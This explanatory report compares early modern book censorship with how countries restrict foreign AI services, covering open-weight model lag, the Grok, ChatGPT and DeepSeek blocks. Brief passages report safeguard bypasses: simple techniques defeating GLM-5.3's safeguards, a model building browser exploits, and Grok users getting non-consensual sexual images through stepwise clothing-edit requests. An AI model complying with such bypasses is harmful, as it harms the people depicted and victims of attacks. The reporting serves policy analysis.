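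This loss is easy to overlook because a list of banned books includes only works already written. A young poet whom every publisher turned down would not appear in the Indexes, or perhaps in any other record.

The database of Italian editions includes only books that survive in at least one copy. If inquisitors had destroyed whole editions, printing would seem to have fallen more than it did. This is unlikely to explain the result, because Comino and colleagues found more than 90% of the listed books in the database. Rome's influence over the Venetian press weakened in the seventeenth century, and printers there eventually issued banned books again.

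### Did scholars choose safer subjects?

Scholars had the same reason for caution as publishers, and they could not easily tell which subjects would remain safe. In 1533, Pope Clement VII heard about Copernicus's theory that the Earth moves around the Sun and liked it, and several senior clerics urged Copernicus to publish. But the Church condemned the theory in 1616 and kept his work on the Index for more than two centuries. Michelangelo Ricci, a capable Roman mathematician of the seventeenth century, gave up mathematics and became an authority on Church law. Blasutto and de la Croix offer him as an example of a move to safer work, although his change of career alone does not prove that safety was his motive.

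The data show a clear decline in Italy. The median number of publications in today's library catalogues is 93 for published scholars active between 1470 and 1539, and 27 for those active between 1680 and 1749. The median for Europe as a whole hardly changed, from 53 to 51. The Church had banned at least one work by 11% of the earlier Italian scholars and 5% of the later ones. Banned scholars had far more publications than the typical scholar, but this gap narrowed over time. That could mean that the most talented people had turned to safer subjects, or that the Church had changed its targets.

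To estimate how much of the decline came from censorship, Blasutto and de la Croix build a model with two kinds of books, compliant and revolutionary. It runs in generations of seventy years:

1. Each author reads a limited number of books and keeps the best idea of each kind.
2. He adds new ideas of his own and drafts one book of each kind.
3. A printer publishes whichever draft is worth more, allowing for the price each kind can fetch. The choice between safe and risky work is therefore formally the printer's.
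4. The Church removes a fraction *β* of the revolutionary books that the next generation would have read. Its authors have less to build on, their revolutionary drafts are worse, and printers choose those drafts less often.

If *m* is the share of revolutionary books in one generation and *m′* is the share in the next, the model's equations reduce to:

*m′* / (1 − *m′*) = (1 − *β*) × [*m* / (1 − *m*)]²

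The square reflects two advantages of a kind of book that is already common. Its past quality made it common, and the next generation will read more of it. The model therefore has a tipping point. Without censorship, revolutionary books gradually take over if their share starts above 50% and disappear if it starts below. Censorship raises the tipping point to 1 / (2 − *β*).

Blasutto and de la Croix estimate that *β* was 18%, which puts the tipping point at about 55%, and that the revolutionary share in 1470–1539 was about 52%. Starting from 51.5%, the formula gives:

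| Period | Revolutionary share without censorship | With 18% censorship |
|---|---|---|
| 1470–1539 | 51.5% | 51.5% |
| 1540–1609 | 53% | 48% |
| 1610–1679 | 56% | 41% |
| 1680–1749 | 62% | 29% |

Removing fewer than one in five revolutionary books is enough to reverse their growth only because Italy starts so close to the tipping point. If the share had started at 56%, the same censorship would have slowed the growth without stopping it. Nobody can observe this share directly, so it is estimated by fitting the model to scholars' publication counts and the proportion of scholars the Church banned.

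### What the 43% figure means

The study's best-known number comes from comparing the model with and without censorship. In 1680–1749, the average logarithm of publications per scholar is 4.2 with censorship and 6.0 without it, which is 43% higher. *Catholic Censorship and the Demise of Knowledge Production in Early Modern Italy*, a notice from the Stockholm School of Economics, where Blasutto works, describes this difference in average logarithms as a "43% decrease in scholarly publication".

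That is a mistake. A fall from 6.0 to 4.2 is 30%, and these figures are natural logarithms, not numbers of publications. A difference of 1.8 between them means a ratio of *e*^1.8, or about 6. Taken literally, the model implies that a typical Italian scholar would have had about six times as many publications without censorship.

An effect that large is hard to believe for a policy that removed 18% of one kind of book, and it is better treated as a reason to doubt the model than as a more dramatic finding. The study has no comparison group of similar Italian scholars who escaped censorship, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the model's assumptions. In alternative versions of the model, the average logarithm is between 27% and 59% higher without censorship. About half of the effect comes from the move to compliant work and half from the missing books.

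Some evidence supports the general direction. Italy's economy also declined, but in the model, keeping income per person constant raises the average logarithm by only 12%. When Blasutto and de la Croix set censorship to zero and choose a lower starting point to match Britain, the model follows the rise of British scholarship fairly well. In Spain and Portugal, where the Inquisition was strict, the median number of publications fell from 47 to 6 over the same two centuries. In France, which was also Catholic but did not accept the Roman Index, it fell from 83 to 62. These comparisons are suggestive, but the countries differed in many other ways.

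### Where notable people settled

A scholar who disliked the restrictions could also leave. Becker and colleagues study this using a large biographical dictionary of the German-speaking lands. Their sample is 3,670 people born before 1650 whose places of birth and death are known. They treat the place of death as the last place of work, and by this measure about four in five had moved.

Cities that printed more banned books attracted more notable migrants, even after allowing for how much each city printed in total. But the relationship is weak. One extra notable migrant corresponds to roughly 800 extra banned editions in a decade, and the average town in the sample printed about two. The relationship appears in Catholic cities but not in Protestant ones, which makes some sense because Protestant cities had no reason to obey the Indexes.

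It is also unclear which came first. Printing banned books may have attracted independent thinkers to a city, but a city that already had many such thinkers would have printed more of their books, and the Church would have banned some of them. When people did move, the city they left lost more than Europe as a whole did, since they could continue their work elsewhere.

Becker and colleagues also report that cities which increased their share of banned books after 1550 had grown more by 1600. This result deserves little weight because the formula in their working paper subtracts the later share from the earlier one. If they calculated it as written, the cities that grew faster were those that had reduced their share of banned books.

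## Where does the comparison between print and AI hold, and where does it fail?

Printers in Paris and Venice dropped banned authors partly because officials nearby could punish them. A country without a frontier AI developer has nobody comparable to punish. How much of the remaining history applies to such a country depends on how closely AI resembles print. The resemblance is different for a hosted service, which stays on the provider's computers, than for an open-weight model, which anyone can download.

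| Feature | Printed book | Hosted AI service | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of producing it | Low enough for a shop of half a dozen people | Enormous computing power for a leading model | Also very high for the best models |
| Cost of one more copy | Paper, labour and carriage | The user gets no copy and pays a little for each use | Almost nothing, but the largest models need expensive hardware |
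| Number of producers | Shops in every major European city within fifty years | About four substantial providers | More, with strong competition |
| Host states | Often small, such as Geneva or Liège | Mostly the United States and China | Mostly the United States and China |
| Can the producer see how people use it? | No | Yes | No |
| Can the producer withdraw it? | Not after sale | Yes, at any time | No |
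| Does it act, or only inform? | Only informs | Can act | Can act |

### Few producers, nearly free copies

An author whose printer got into trouble could usually find another printer. When the authorities in Cologne stopped the printing of Tyndale's New Testament, a shop in Worms finished it. But very few organisations could finish a frontier model that another developer had to abandon. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, counts only four substantial providers of closed models (models whose weights are kept private). Computing power is also concentrated. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, leaving about 18% for all other countries.

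Controlling production should work better for AI than it did for books, at least for a while, because few rivals could build what one developer refuses to build. But only a host country can use this advantage directly.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, controlling the model's spread is much harder than controlling the spread of books was. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 3 trillion parameters (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). At one byte each, they would fill 3 terabytes. Downloading them at one gigabit per second would take under seven hours, far less time than the Neuchâtel firm's customers waited for a bale of books.

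The earlier model of smuggling also fails for files. A publisher lost money on every book that inspectors seized, so a high enough seizure rate ended the trade. A file can spread after a single successful download, because everyone else can copy it from the person who has it. If a filter at the border stops 99% of attempts and 500 people try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^500, or more than 99%.

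Running the copy is harder. A 3-terabyte file is too large for the memory of any single AI chip, and even Moonshot has had trouble finding enough computers. Krywko (2026) reports in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* that the company stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling the previous model, Kimi K3, in July 2026, because it was short of capacity. Publishing the weights lets other companies host the model. Most people will therefore probably use the largest open-weight models through a hosting company, and a government can inspect that company if the company is inside the country.

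This opportunity may not last long for any given level of capability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of the research group's findings, includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough to run on consumer hardware match the performance of frontier models within a year. A government banning such a model would have to find out what people had on their own computers. The dukes of Bavaria had a similar problem when they interrogated 150 people in Munich about their books.

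### Hosted services resemble foreign newspapers

A book was useful for as long as its owner kept it, but a newspaper subscriber needed a new issue every few days. The French foreign ministry had power over Dutch editors because they depended on the royal post to deliver each issue. A hosted AI service likewise has to reach its users again for every answer, and its provider loses income if a country manages to block it.

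AI answers are cheap. Moonshot charges $10 for a million tokens of output, according to Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). A million tokens, which are words or parts of words, make roughly 750,000 English words. At that price, text the length of a 100,000-word book costs about $1.30, plus a smaller charge for the user's requests. A provider can therefore serve a small country without printing or shipping anything, but it also loses little by leaving.

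An AI provider has far more control than a newspaper editor had. Jean Luzac could print a retraction in the next *Gazette de Leyde*, but he could not alter the copies already in Paris. An AI provider can see what its users ask, close an account, change its answers in one country only, or withdraw the service altogether.

This control allows some protections that no early modern state had. A provider can notice someone using its model for fraud and stop them, whereas a printer never learned what his readers did. But a government that can compel the provider could also find out what each person has asked without searching anyone's house.

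### How far behind are open-weight models?

Open-weight models are currently only months behind the best closed models. If they were years behind, a country could concentrate on the few companies that run hosted services.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag between open-weight and closed models by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched or exceeded an open-weight model's score on a general index of AI ability. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best open-weight model, with a score of 337. A closed model, Claude Fable 5.1, had reached that level 93 days earlier, and its successor led with 368.

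The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November. Over the next 29 days it grew to 93, because no better open-weight model appeared. Any single measurement of the gap therefore depends partly on how recently someone released a good model. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models, which would make the true gap longer.

Other measurements cover different abilities and models:

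| Ability | Open-weight model | Gap behind closed models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro (best overall) | 93 days | Raschka |
| General, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo (best American) | 177 days | Raschka |
| General, January to May 2026 | Most capable models, on average | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Cybersecurity, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |

The cybersecurity estimate comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* and covers GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for the British government, found a gap of 4 to 7 months for two other open-weight models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the gap through most of 2025 at 6 to 10 months. These tests suggest that open-weight models lag further in hacking than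 in general ability, so a government worried about cyberattacks should not rely on the general index.

A recent case shows how useful a few months can be to defenders. In April 2026 the American developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated cyberattacks on its own, and limited access to trusted organisations that defend computer systems. Those organisations used it to find more than 10,000 weaknesses in important software. By September, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 also had strong cyberattack abilities. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time.

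Fasano and colleagues wrote for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but an evaluation by the non-profit SaferAI supports their findings. The earlier GLM-5.2 refused none of the evaluation's offensive cybersecurity or risky biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Even if Z.ai had added better safeguards, it could not have enforced them on copies that people had already downloaded.

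French diplomats had a similar weakness when they pursued a libel's first edition and neglected later ones. Their efforts could still delay a book until the scandal had passed. Delaying a dangerous model helps in a different way, by giving defenders time to repair software before more attackers have the model. A non-host country benefits only if its own hospitals and ministries install the repairs in time.

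### A book needed a reader to act on it

An AI model can do much of the work that a printed manual could only explain. Someone who read a manual on lock-picking still had to learn the skill and pick the lock. Epoch AI lists a test in which GLM-5.3 studied security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model turned the fixes into working attacks on six versions of the browser, at a cost of about $1,000 each.

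Early modern governments mostly worried about what a book would make people believe. An AI-run attack harms its victim without persuading anyone, even if the victim has never used the model. A country could block every foreign service, find every downloaded copy, and still be attacked by someone running the model elsewhere.

A libel about the French queen could also damage her reputation at foreign courts without entering France, but most of the books French inspectors looked for could do little harm in France until they reached French readers. Dividing control into production, entry and use therefore fits AI imperfectly. It covers a bank's use of a foreign model to judge loans, but not an attack from abroad, which is a matter for cyber defence and international policing.

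### The most powerful states are now the hosts

Much of France's success came from being larger than neighbours such as Geneva and Liège, which depended on its trade. A non-host country today must make its request to the United States or China, which are both powerful and have reasons to want their AI companies to succeed abroad. Kenya cannot put the kind of pressure on the United States that France put on Geneva. Even Japan and the European Union, which are much better placed, depend on the United States or China for the most capable models.

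France's dealings with Britain are a closer precedent. France ended up paying Morande to keep quiet, which encouraged other exiles to threaten libels. A country that offered a foreign developer money to remove a dangerous feature could likewise encourage other developers to make threats for money, though a large company has more to lose than Morande did, including its reputation.

The asymmetry in power between states weakens appeals to a foreign government much more than other kinds of pressure, because those appeals depend heavily on the two states' relative strength. Pressure on a foreign company through its customers depends more on the size of the market. A leading AI company has customers in many countries, as the *Gazette de Leyde* did, so losing a small market would do it little harm.

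Another difference slightly favours today's non-host countries. The Dutch Republic often failed to act on complaints because authority there was decentralised. The American and Chinese governments have much more power over the developers in their territory, so the main obstacle is unwillingness to help. They are most likely to help when they share the complaining country's aim. Officials in the Low Countries, for example, arrested Tyndale under their own heresy laws. A host government will also find it easier to act against fraud or sexual imagery of children than against criticism of a foreign president.

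### Is AI regulation another form of censorship?

Print controls mainly suppressed belief and criticism, while AI rules mostly cite safety, privacy or fraud. A history of censorship may therefore seem a strange guide to AI policy.

One objection, based on free expression, is that the purposes of print censorship and AI regulation are closer than they look. People use AI models to learn, write and argue, so restricting a model's output also restricts what its users may read. Early modern censors also believed they were preventing harm, since they thought a heretical book could endanger the reader's soul and the peace of the state. A government could use the word "safety" just as broadly. Some governments still ban books, and the political scientist Kuru (2026) reports in *The Ottoman Printing Press Debate* that religious scholars in Malaysia banned his book on authoritarianism in Muslim societies.

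Filtering by an AI service could also be harder to notice than censorship of a book. The owner of an expurgated book could see the inked-out passages, but a chatbot's answer may give no sign that the provider has removed part of it. If the government's rule is vague, a cautious provider may remove more than the government wanted, much as Venetian publishers turned away new authors.

Many AI rules do not concern ideas. A law that makes a hospital test a diagnostic system before relying on it does not stop anyone from reading or publishing, and neither does a duty to report serious accidents. The same is true of rules against using AI to steal money or break into computers, which are crimes whatever tool the criminal uses.

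This reply seems right for those rules, but it does not cover everything governments might call safety. A ban on "misinformation" about an election could easily become a ban on criticism. Technical knowledge is harder to classify. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that the cyber abilities they warn about can also help people defend their systems, so refusing every question about software weaknesses would hinder those people too.

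The comparison with print holds best for rules that officials cannot apply without judging opinions. Deciding whether a chatbot has insulted the nation is a censor's job, so the history of print is a direct warning about rules on what AI may say. An inspector can check whether a bank tested its loan system without knowing anyone's politics. For rules like this, on how organisations use AI, the history is mainly evidence about enforcement.

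### What can England's printing laws teach AI regulators?

*Understanding technology regulation through history* (Cinar, 2025), one of the more careful attempts to draw lessons from print, follows English law from the arrival of printing in the 1470s to the Statute of Anne, the copyright law of 1710. It finds that regulators supported printing at first and restricted it when it threatened their interests. Rules often came out of dealings between interest groups, and economic power mattered most in deciding who got their way. When these groups formed alliances, as the state did with the Stationers' Company, only disruptive outside events corrected the results.

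In McGill University's *What the history of the printing press can teach us* (2025), Cinar compares the influence of early printers with that of today's technology giants. Cinar concludes that people needed both money and a direct stake in the technology to influence the rules, and that a wider range of groups was needed to prevent monopoly and censorship.

The account of how interest groups shaped the rules fits the English laws well. In 1662, for example, Parliament gave the owner of English rights half the penalty for illegal imports. The recommendation to involve more groups has weaker support, because it partly depends on what would have happened if England had involved more groups from the start, and a study of one country has no comparable case where that happened.

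England also had its own printers. The crown needed the Stationers to search shops and ports, and they needed it to protect their monopoly. A non-host government cannot make this bargain with a developer that has no obligation to it, but it can make one with local banks, telephone companies and software sellers, which have money and a stake in AI. If Cinar is right about economic power, these companies will probably have more influence over the rules than the people their decisions affect.

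Cinar uses print to look for recurring patterns rather than ready-made policies, and does not assume that officials enforced early modern laws consistently. The study's evidence therefore helps explain why governments wrote certain rules, but it is not meant to settle whether those rules kept foreign books out.

### Did an Ottoman printing ban cause decline?

A more popular lesson comes from the Ottoman Empire. In November 2023 Omar Al Olama, the United Arab Emirates' minister for AI, told a business conference that the Middle East had "overregulated" the printing press by banning it for 200 years. *World's first AI minister likens risk of overregulation to calligraphers* (Hetzner, 2023) reports that he gave three reasons for the ban: calligraphers feared for their jobs, religious scholars feared false copies of the Quran, and the sultan's advisers wanted to see how printing affected other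 societies first. He warned that governments could make the same mistake with AI.

Historians have never found the Ottoman edict against printing in Arabic characters. Sultan Bayezid II is usually said to have issued it in 1485 and Selim I to have renewed it in 1515, with death as the penalty. *The Political Economy of Mass Printing* (Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin, 2010) traces one modern reference to the edict to an article of 1911. Five years later, another scholar objected that the Ottoman archives held no edicts from before 1553, so the article's writer could not have seen the edict.

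The story is much older than that article. Schwartz (*Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?*, 2017) argues that it began as a rumour in early modern Europe, was adopted by Ottomans in the nineteenth century, and was then repeated by historians. Her teacher, the book historian Blair (2023), traces it to the French writer André Thevet, who made the claim in 1584 without giving evidence.

The absence of an edict does not prove that people were free to print. Coşgel and colleagues think there was a severe restriction of some kind. When Sultan Ahmed III allowed İbrahim Müteferrika to open a Turkish press in the 1720s, his order said that printing would be "unveiled like a bride" and not hidden again, which sounds like the end of a prohibition. Lack of skill was not the obstacle, since Jewish immigrants had a press in Istanbul in 1493 and Armenians had one in the 1560s.

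They also explain why a ruler might refuse a technology that would make his country richer. In their model, *θ* measures the most productive use of the technology that he allows, and *θ* = 1 means that nobody uses it. Output rises in proportion to *θ*, but the share he can collect in tax changes with *e*^(*γθ*). The number *γ* is negative if the technology weakens the people who persuade his subjects to obey. His revenue is then proportional to:

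*θ* × *e*^(*γθ*)

In an invented case, free printing would quadruple output and *γ* is −0.5. The ruler's revenue is 61 units without printing, 74 if he allows uses up to *θ* = 2, and 54 if he allows all uses. He therefore prefers a partial restriction, although his subjects would produce most without one. If *γ* is below −1, he does best to ban the technology.

Coşgel and colleagues argue that Ottoman sultans relied on religious scholars for support, and that print threatened the scholars' control of teaching. A ban on printing in one script was also easy to enforce, much like Henry VIII's ban on English-language books printed abroad. But the model shows only that a sultan could have had a motive to restrict printing. It also has to account for the Christian works that a press in Aleppo printed in Arabic from 1706, before Müteferrika received permission to print.

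Historians who doubt the ban emphasise the Ottomans' own choice to keep using manuscripts. *The Order and Disorder of Communication* describes them as familiar with print but content to circulate nearly all their writing in manuscript. If a ban had been the only obstacle, printing should have spread quickly once the sultan approved it. He predicted in his 1727 order that books would become numerous, but Ayalon, in *The Arabic Print Revolution*, finds that printing in the Turkish- and Arabic-speaking parts of the empire began in earnest only in the nineteenth century. The calligraphers' role is also doubtful, since *Reconsidering the Role of Ulema and Scribal Actors in the Ottoman Transition* (2023) finds that they and religious scholars helped run the Ottoman Imperial Press.

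Kuru rejects the view that Ottomans had no need for print. He blames an alliance between religious scholars and the state for a three-century delay in adopting it, and accuses some Western historians of giving religious conservatives an excuse. But even he does not treat a printing ban as the cause of decline. He dates the alliance's beginnings to the eleventh century, four hundred years before Gutenberg, and cites a Muslim historian who was already describing a decline in scholarship in the late fourteenth century.

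There is therefore better evidence that officials restricted or discouraged printing in some way than there is for the famous edicts, and little evidence that a ban ruined Middle Eastern science. Al Olama may still be right that governments can regulate AI too heavily. But his example concerns people who wanted to use a technology in their own country, and the same empire let foreigners sell printed books there. In 1588 the sultan allowed two Italian merchants to import them, and the books that came from abroad included Christian texts in Arabic.

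## Can a country keep a foreign AI service out?

The French foreign ministry could cut off a Dutch newspaper because the royal post delivered it. A hosted AI service instead reaches its users through several companies, and a government has authority over some of them. Italy restricted ChatGPT in 2023, several countries restricted the Chinese service DeepSeek from 2025, and Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok in January 2026. ChatGPT and Grok both returned within about a month, after their providers agreed to make changes.

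### Where a government can restrict access

Internet providers are the closest modern equivalent of the entry towns in the French book code. A government can order them to stop looking up a website's address or to stop carrying traffic to it. The Philippine telecommunications regulator blocked Grok within 24 hours of a request, according to DZRH, a Manila radio station.

But a customer can get around this with a virtual private network (VPN), which sends encrypted traffic through a computer in another country. The internet provider sees only a connection to the VPN. Encryption also makes it hard to block part of a website. Grok has its own app, but it also answers people inside the social network X, and an internet provider would have to block all of X to stop those answers.

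App stores offer narrower control. Apple and Google can withdraw an app in one country, but this mostly reduces the number of new users. People who have already installed the app usually keep it, and anyone else can open the service in a web browser.

Banks and card companies can refuse to pass on payments to a provider. This reduces the provider's income but does not stop free use, and some customers can still pay with foreign cards. Blocking payments would matter more if the provider reserved a risky feature for paying subscribers.

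The provider can also turn the service off in one country by checking where its users are, usually from their internet addresses, which is called geoblocking. This is the most precise method because the provider can remove a single feature and leave the rest. But it needs the provider's cooperation, and users can get around a check that relies only on internet addresses by using a VPN.

Restricting one service may also leave the same company's technology available in another product. While ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy, programmers there could still use GitHub Copilot, a coding tool that relied on OpenAI's models.

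### Three countries block Grok

In December 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, let Grok edit images on X. A user could reply to a woman's photograph and ask Grok to undress her, and the result would appear publicly in the same conversation. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, point out that this used to require finding a tool, obtaining a photograph, making the image in private and posting it elsewhere. They cite an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that people used Grok to make millions of sexualised images of real people, including children, in the following weeks.

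Malaysia's communications regulator first tried to negotiate, sending notices to X and xAI in January that demanded stronger safeguards. X replied on 7 and 9 January, but its answers relied mainly on users reporting abuse, according to the Malaysian technology site SoyaCincau (2026). The regulator found this inadequate because the risk came from the tool's design. *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds* (Ng and Tarigan, 2026) reports that xAI limited image generation and editing to paying users around the same time, but critics thought this did not fully address the problem.

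On 10 January 2026, Indonesia became the first country to block Grok. Officials had found no effective safeguards to stop people from making pornography out of photographs of Indonesian residents. The digital affairs minister, Meutya Hafid, called such images a serious violation of human rights and asked X for an explanation (Bernama, *Indonesia Temporarily Blocks Access to Grok Over AI-Generated Deepfake Concerns*, 2026).

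Malaysia followed on 11 January. Its regulator said access would return only when effective safeguards were in place, but that it was still open to talks with the companies. Two days later it announced legal action against them, according to LexisNexis' *Grok AI issue* (2026). The Philippines banned Grok on 16 January, also over sexual deepfakes and the risk to women and minors. RSIS (2026), a Singapore research institute, commented that the three countries, once seen as slow to adopt AI oversight, had become early movers.

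The Malaysian restriction had some immediate effect. An AFP reporter in Kuala Lumpur sent prompts to Grok that Sunday and got no response, according to a report carried by LexisNexis. One reporter's test cannot show how many people still reached Grok through a VPN or another route.

### What X and xAI promised

The Philippines lifted its ban on Grok after five days. Interaksyon's *Philippines to restore access to Grok after developer commits to safety fixes* (2026) quotes the country's cybercrime agency as saying the platform would "no longer use any content manipulation". According to DZRH, xAI agreed that the local version of Grok would exclude pornography entirely and drop the image-manipulation features people used for deepfakes. The communications ministry reported that several agencies had first assessed the technical side, according to Newsbytes.PH's *DICT lifts ban on Grok after safeguards,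 compliance commitments* (2026). Renato Paraiso, a cybercrime official, told the marketing trade publication MARKETECH APAC, "We checked the safeguards that xAI has put in place, and we are satisfied". But the agency still expected to meet formally with xAI to settle the terms.

Malaysia restored access on 23 January, after X confirmed that it had added the required safety measures (Bernama, 2026). The regulator did not say what these measures were, so outsiders cannot easily check whether X has kept its side of the agreement.

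Indonesia gave the clearest account of its conditions. The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia lets Grok resume, lifting ban over sexualised images* (2026) reports that X submitted a written commitment with concrete steps to improve the service and prevent abuse. On 1 February the ministry announced that it was restoring access conditionally and would keep verifying X's measures. Alexander Sabar, a senior ministry official, called the commitment "the basis for evaluation, not the end of the supervision process". ContentAsia's *Malaysia, Philippines, Indonesia lift Grok block* (2026) had already listed Indonesia among the countries with access on 26 January, so some users may have regained access before the announcement.

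### Did the blocks change Grok?

The main public change came on 14 January, when X announced that it had stopped the Grok account from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing, for all users, including paying ones. It would also geoblock the generation of images of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothing wherever such images were illegal, according to Kapoor (2026), in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*.

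The Philippine ban came two days after this announcement, so it cannot have caused it. Indonesia and Malaysia had already blocked Grok, but authorities in larger markets were also putting pressure on the company. Britain's media regulator had opened an investigation on 12 January that could lead to a fine of up to 10% of X's qualifying global revenue and a court order blocking the site. California announced an investigation on the 14th, and the European Commission had sharply criticised xAI. The company had limited image editing to subscribers before any country blocked Grok, which suggests that publicity alone had some effect.

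The two Asian blocks were therefore probably one influence among several, and perhaps not the largest. The Philippine agreement is better evidence that a block can win concessions, because xAI reportedly agreed to remove image-manipulation features from the local version only after the ban. But that account comes from officials who had reason to present their ban as a success.

The changes did not stop the abuse. Fontana and colleagues collected about two million public Grok conversations on X between 19 February and 27 March 2026, after all three countries had restored access. Grok generated an image in 51,477 of these, and 50,041 could still be analysed. An AI model flagged 2,643 as likely sexual images of real people made without consent, and a human reviewer confirmed 1,526, about 3% of those analysed.

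Since the study has no figures from before the blocks and does not separate countries, it cannot show whether the new safeguards reduced the abuse or worked better in Indonesia than in Britain. It does help explain how people got past the safeguards. Many users asked Grok to open a shirt, make a dress transparent or change a pose, often in several small steps, without ever asking for nudity. A filter that looks at each request separately could easily miss the result.

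The nine most active of the 839 users involved in the confirmed cases accounted for a fifth of those cases. X could close those nine accounts without affecting anyone else, whereas a government that blocks Grok also cuts off everyone who uses it harmlessly.

### Italy's suspension of ChatGPT

Three years earlier, Italy had used a temporary restriction to get an AI provider to make changes. On 30 March 2023 its data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing Italian users' data. The authority saw no legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train the models. OpenAI itself blocked the service in Italy. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company would "of course defer" to the Italian government and stop offering ChatGPT there, according to The Decoder (2023).

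The Garante's *ChatGPT* notice of 12 April gave OpenAI until the end of the month to explain how it used people's data, ask Italian users to declare that they were adults, and let people object to the use of their data or have false statements about them corrected or deleted. OpenAI also had to submit a plan for proper age checks by 31 May and run an information campaign in the Italian media. ChatGPT returned in late April, after OpenAI responded to the authority's concerns.

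The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024, but a court in Rome annulled the fine on 18 March 2026, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, reports that the decision was based almost entirely on one procedural point. Losing its Italian users for four weeks had already led OpenAI to make changes, which did not depend on the fine being upheld.

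Economists used the suspension to study what happens when workers suddenly lose an AI tool. They compared programmers in Italy with programmers in nearby countries, using public records from GitHub, a website where people store and share code. Their results differ a good deal:

| Study | Period after the ban began | Main result for Italian programmers |
|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | Two business days, then three more | About 50% less likely to release software at first, then a recovery |
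| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Four working days | No systematic change in experienced users' overall output; a short rise among less experienced users |
| Bonabi and colleagues, 2025 | The four-week ban and four weeks after it | Productivity 6.4% lower without ChatGPT |

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) found the 50% fall only in software releases, and only among programmers who listed an employer or other organisation. The fall was small in absolute terms because releases are rare. The chance that a programmer released something on a given day was about 2.4%, and the ban reduced it by 1.2 percentage points. Broader measures of output showed no clear change.

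*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) replaced that paper and studied more than 36,000 users. Less experienced programmers were about 10% more likely to do some productive work in the first two business days without ChatGPT. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that beginners had been losing time on faulty answers they could not easily recognise. Experienced programmers did slightly less routine work, such as fixing bugs.

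Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal for four months and found that ChatGPT improved beginners' productivity the most. They argue that a few days is too short to judge software projects, which go through repeated rounds of design, coding and testing. Italian programmers also took up new programming languages 8.4% less during the ban.

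The longer study is a better guide to the harm a lasting block would do. But ChatGPT was much weaker in 2023 than current models, and fewer people had built their work around it. Losing a leading service today could be more disruptive, although workers would have more alternatives.

### Restrictions on DeepSeek

Governments had a different worry about DeepSeek, whose privacy policy states that it stores users' data on servers in China. Italy's data protection authority ordered a nationwide block on 28 January 2025, according to Fortune (2025). Most other governments chose narrower restrictions:

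| Place | Restriction | What it left available |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan and Australia, February 2025 | Ban on government use | Private use |
| South Korea, February 2025 | No new app downloads; separate limits on government use | Copies of the app already installed |
| Germany, June 2025 | Request that Apple and Google remove the app | The website |
| Czech Republic, July 2025 | Ban on use in public administration | Private use |

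South Korea's suspension of DeepSeek was another case of bargaining. DeepSeek acknowledged that it had not fully taken the country's data protection rules into account, and the app became available again at the end of April 2025. China's foreign ministry had urged South Korea not to "politicize" trade issues, according to GZERO Media's *South Korea halts downloads of DeepSeek*. A country that restricts a foreign service may therefore have to deal with the company's home government as well as the company.

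Governments could enforce the bans on government use without DeepSeek's cooperation because they control their own computers and employ the people who use them. Australia, for example, ordered its agencies to prevent the use of DeepSeek products and remove any they found, according to Digital Rights Monitor. As of 7 January 2026, Insurance Journal's *Governments, Regulators Increase Scrutiny of Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek* (2026) still listed the Australian, Taiwanese and Czech bans and the German request.

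### How many people want to get around a block?

A block that is easy to get around can still keep most people out if few of them care enough to avoid it. Two economists, Chen and Yang, tested this by giving randomly chosen students in Beijing tools for getting past China's internet censorship. According to Kreitmeir and Raschky's summary of the results, access alone did not increase the students' demand for uncensored information. Students who were also encouraged to use such information read more of it, and their knowledge and political beliefs changed.

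Italians looked for ways around the ban on ChatGPT without being encouraged to. Google searches about VPNs rose after the ban, and so did the use of Tor, a network that hides where a user is connecting from. Many of these people had presumably used ChatGPT already and knew what it could do for them. A government may therefore find it easier to keep out a service before it becomes popular than to remove one that people use every day.

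In the earlier model of book smuggling, a forbidden book stayed profitable for longer when readers had no legal substitute. The same applies to AI services. Someone who wants help with an email has little reason to pay for a VPN when one chatbot disappears, because they can switch to another. But reputable services refuse to make sexual images of a classmate, so a person who wants them may go to a site that specialises in them. Fontana and colleagues cite research finding that a new American law did not reduce activity on three forums for making such images.

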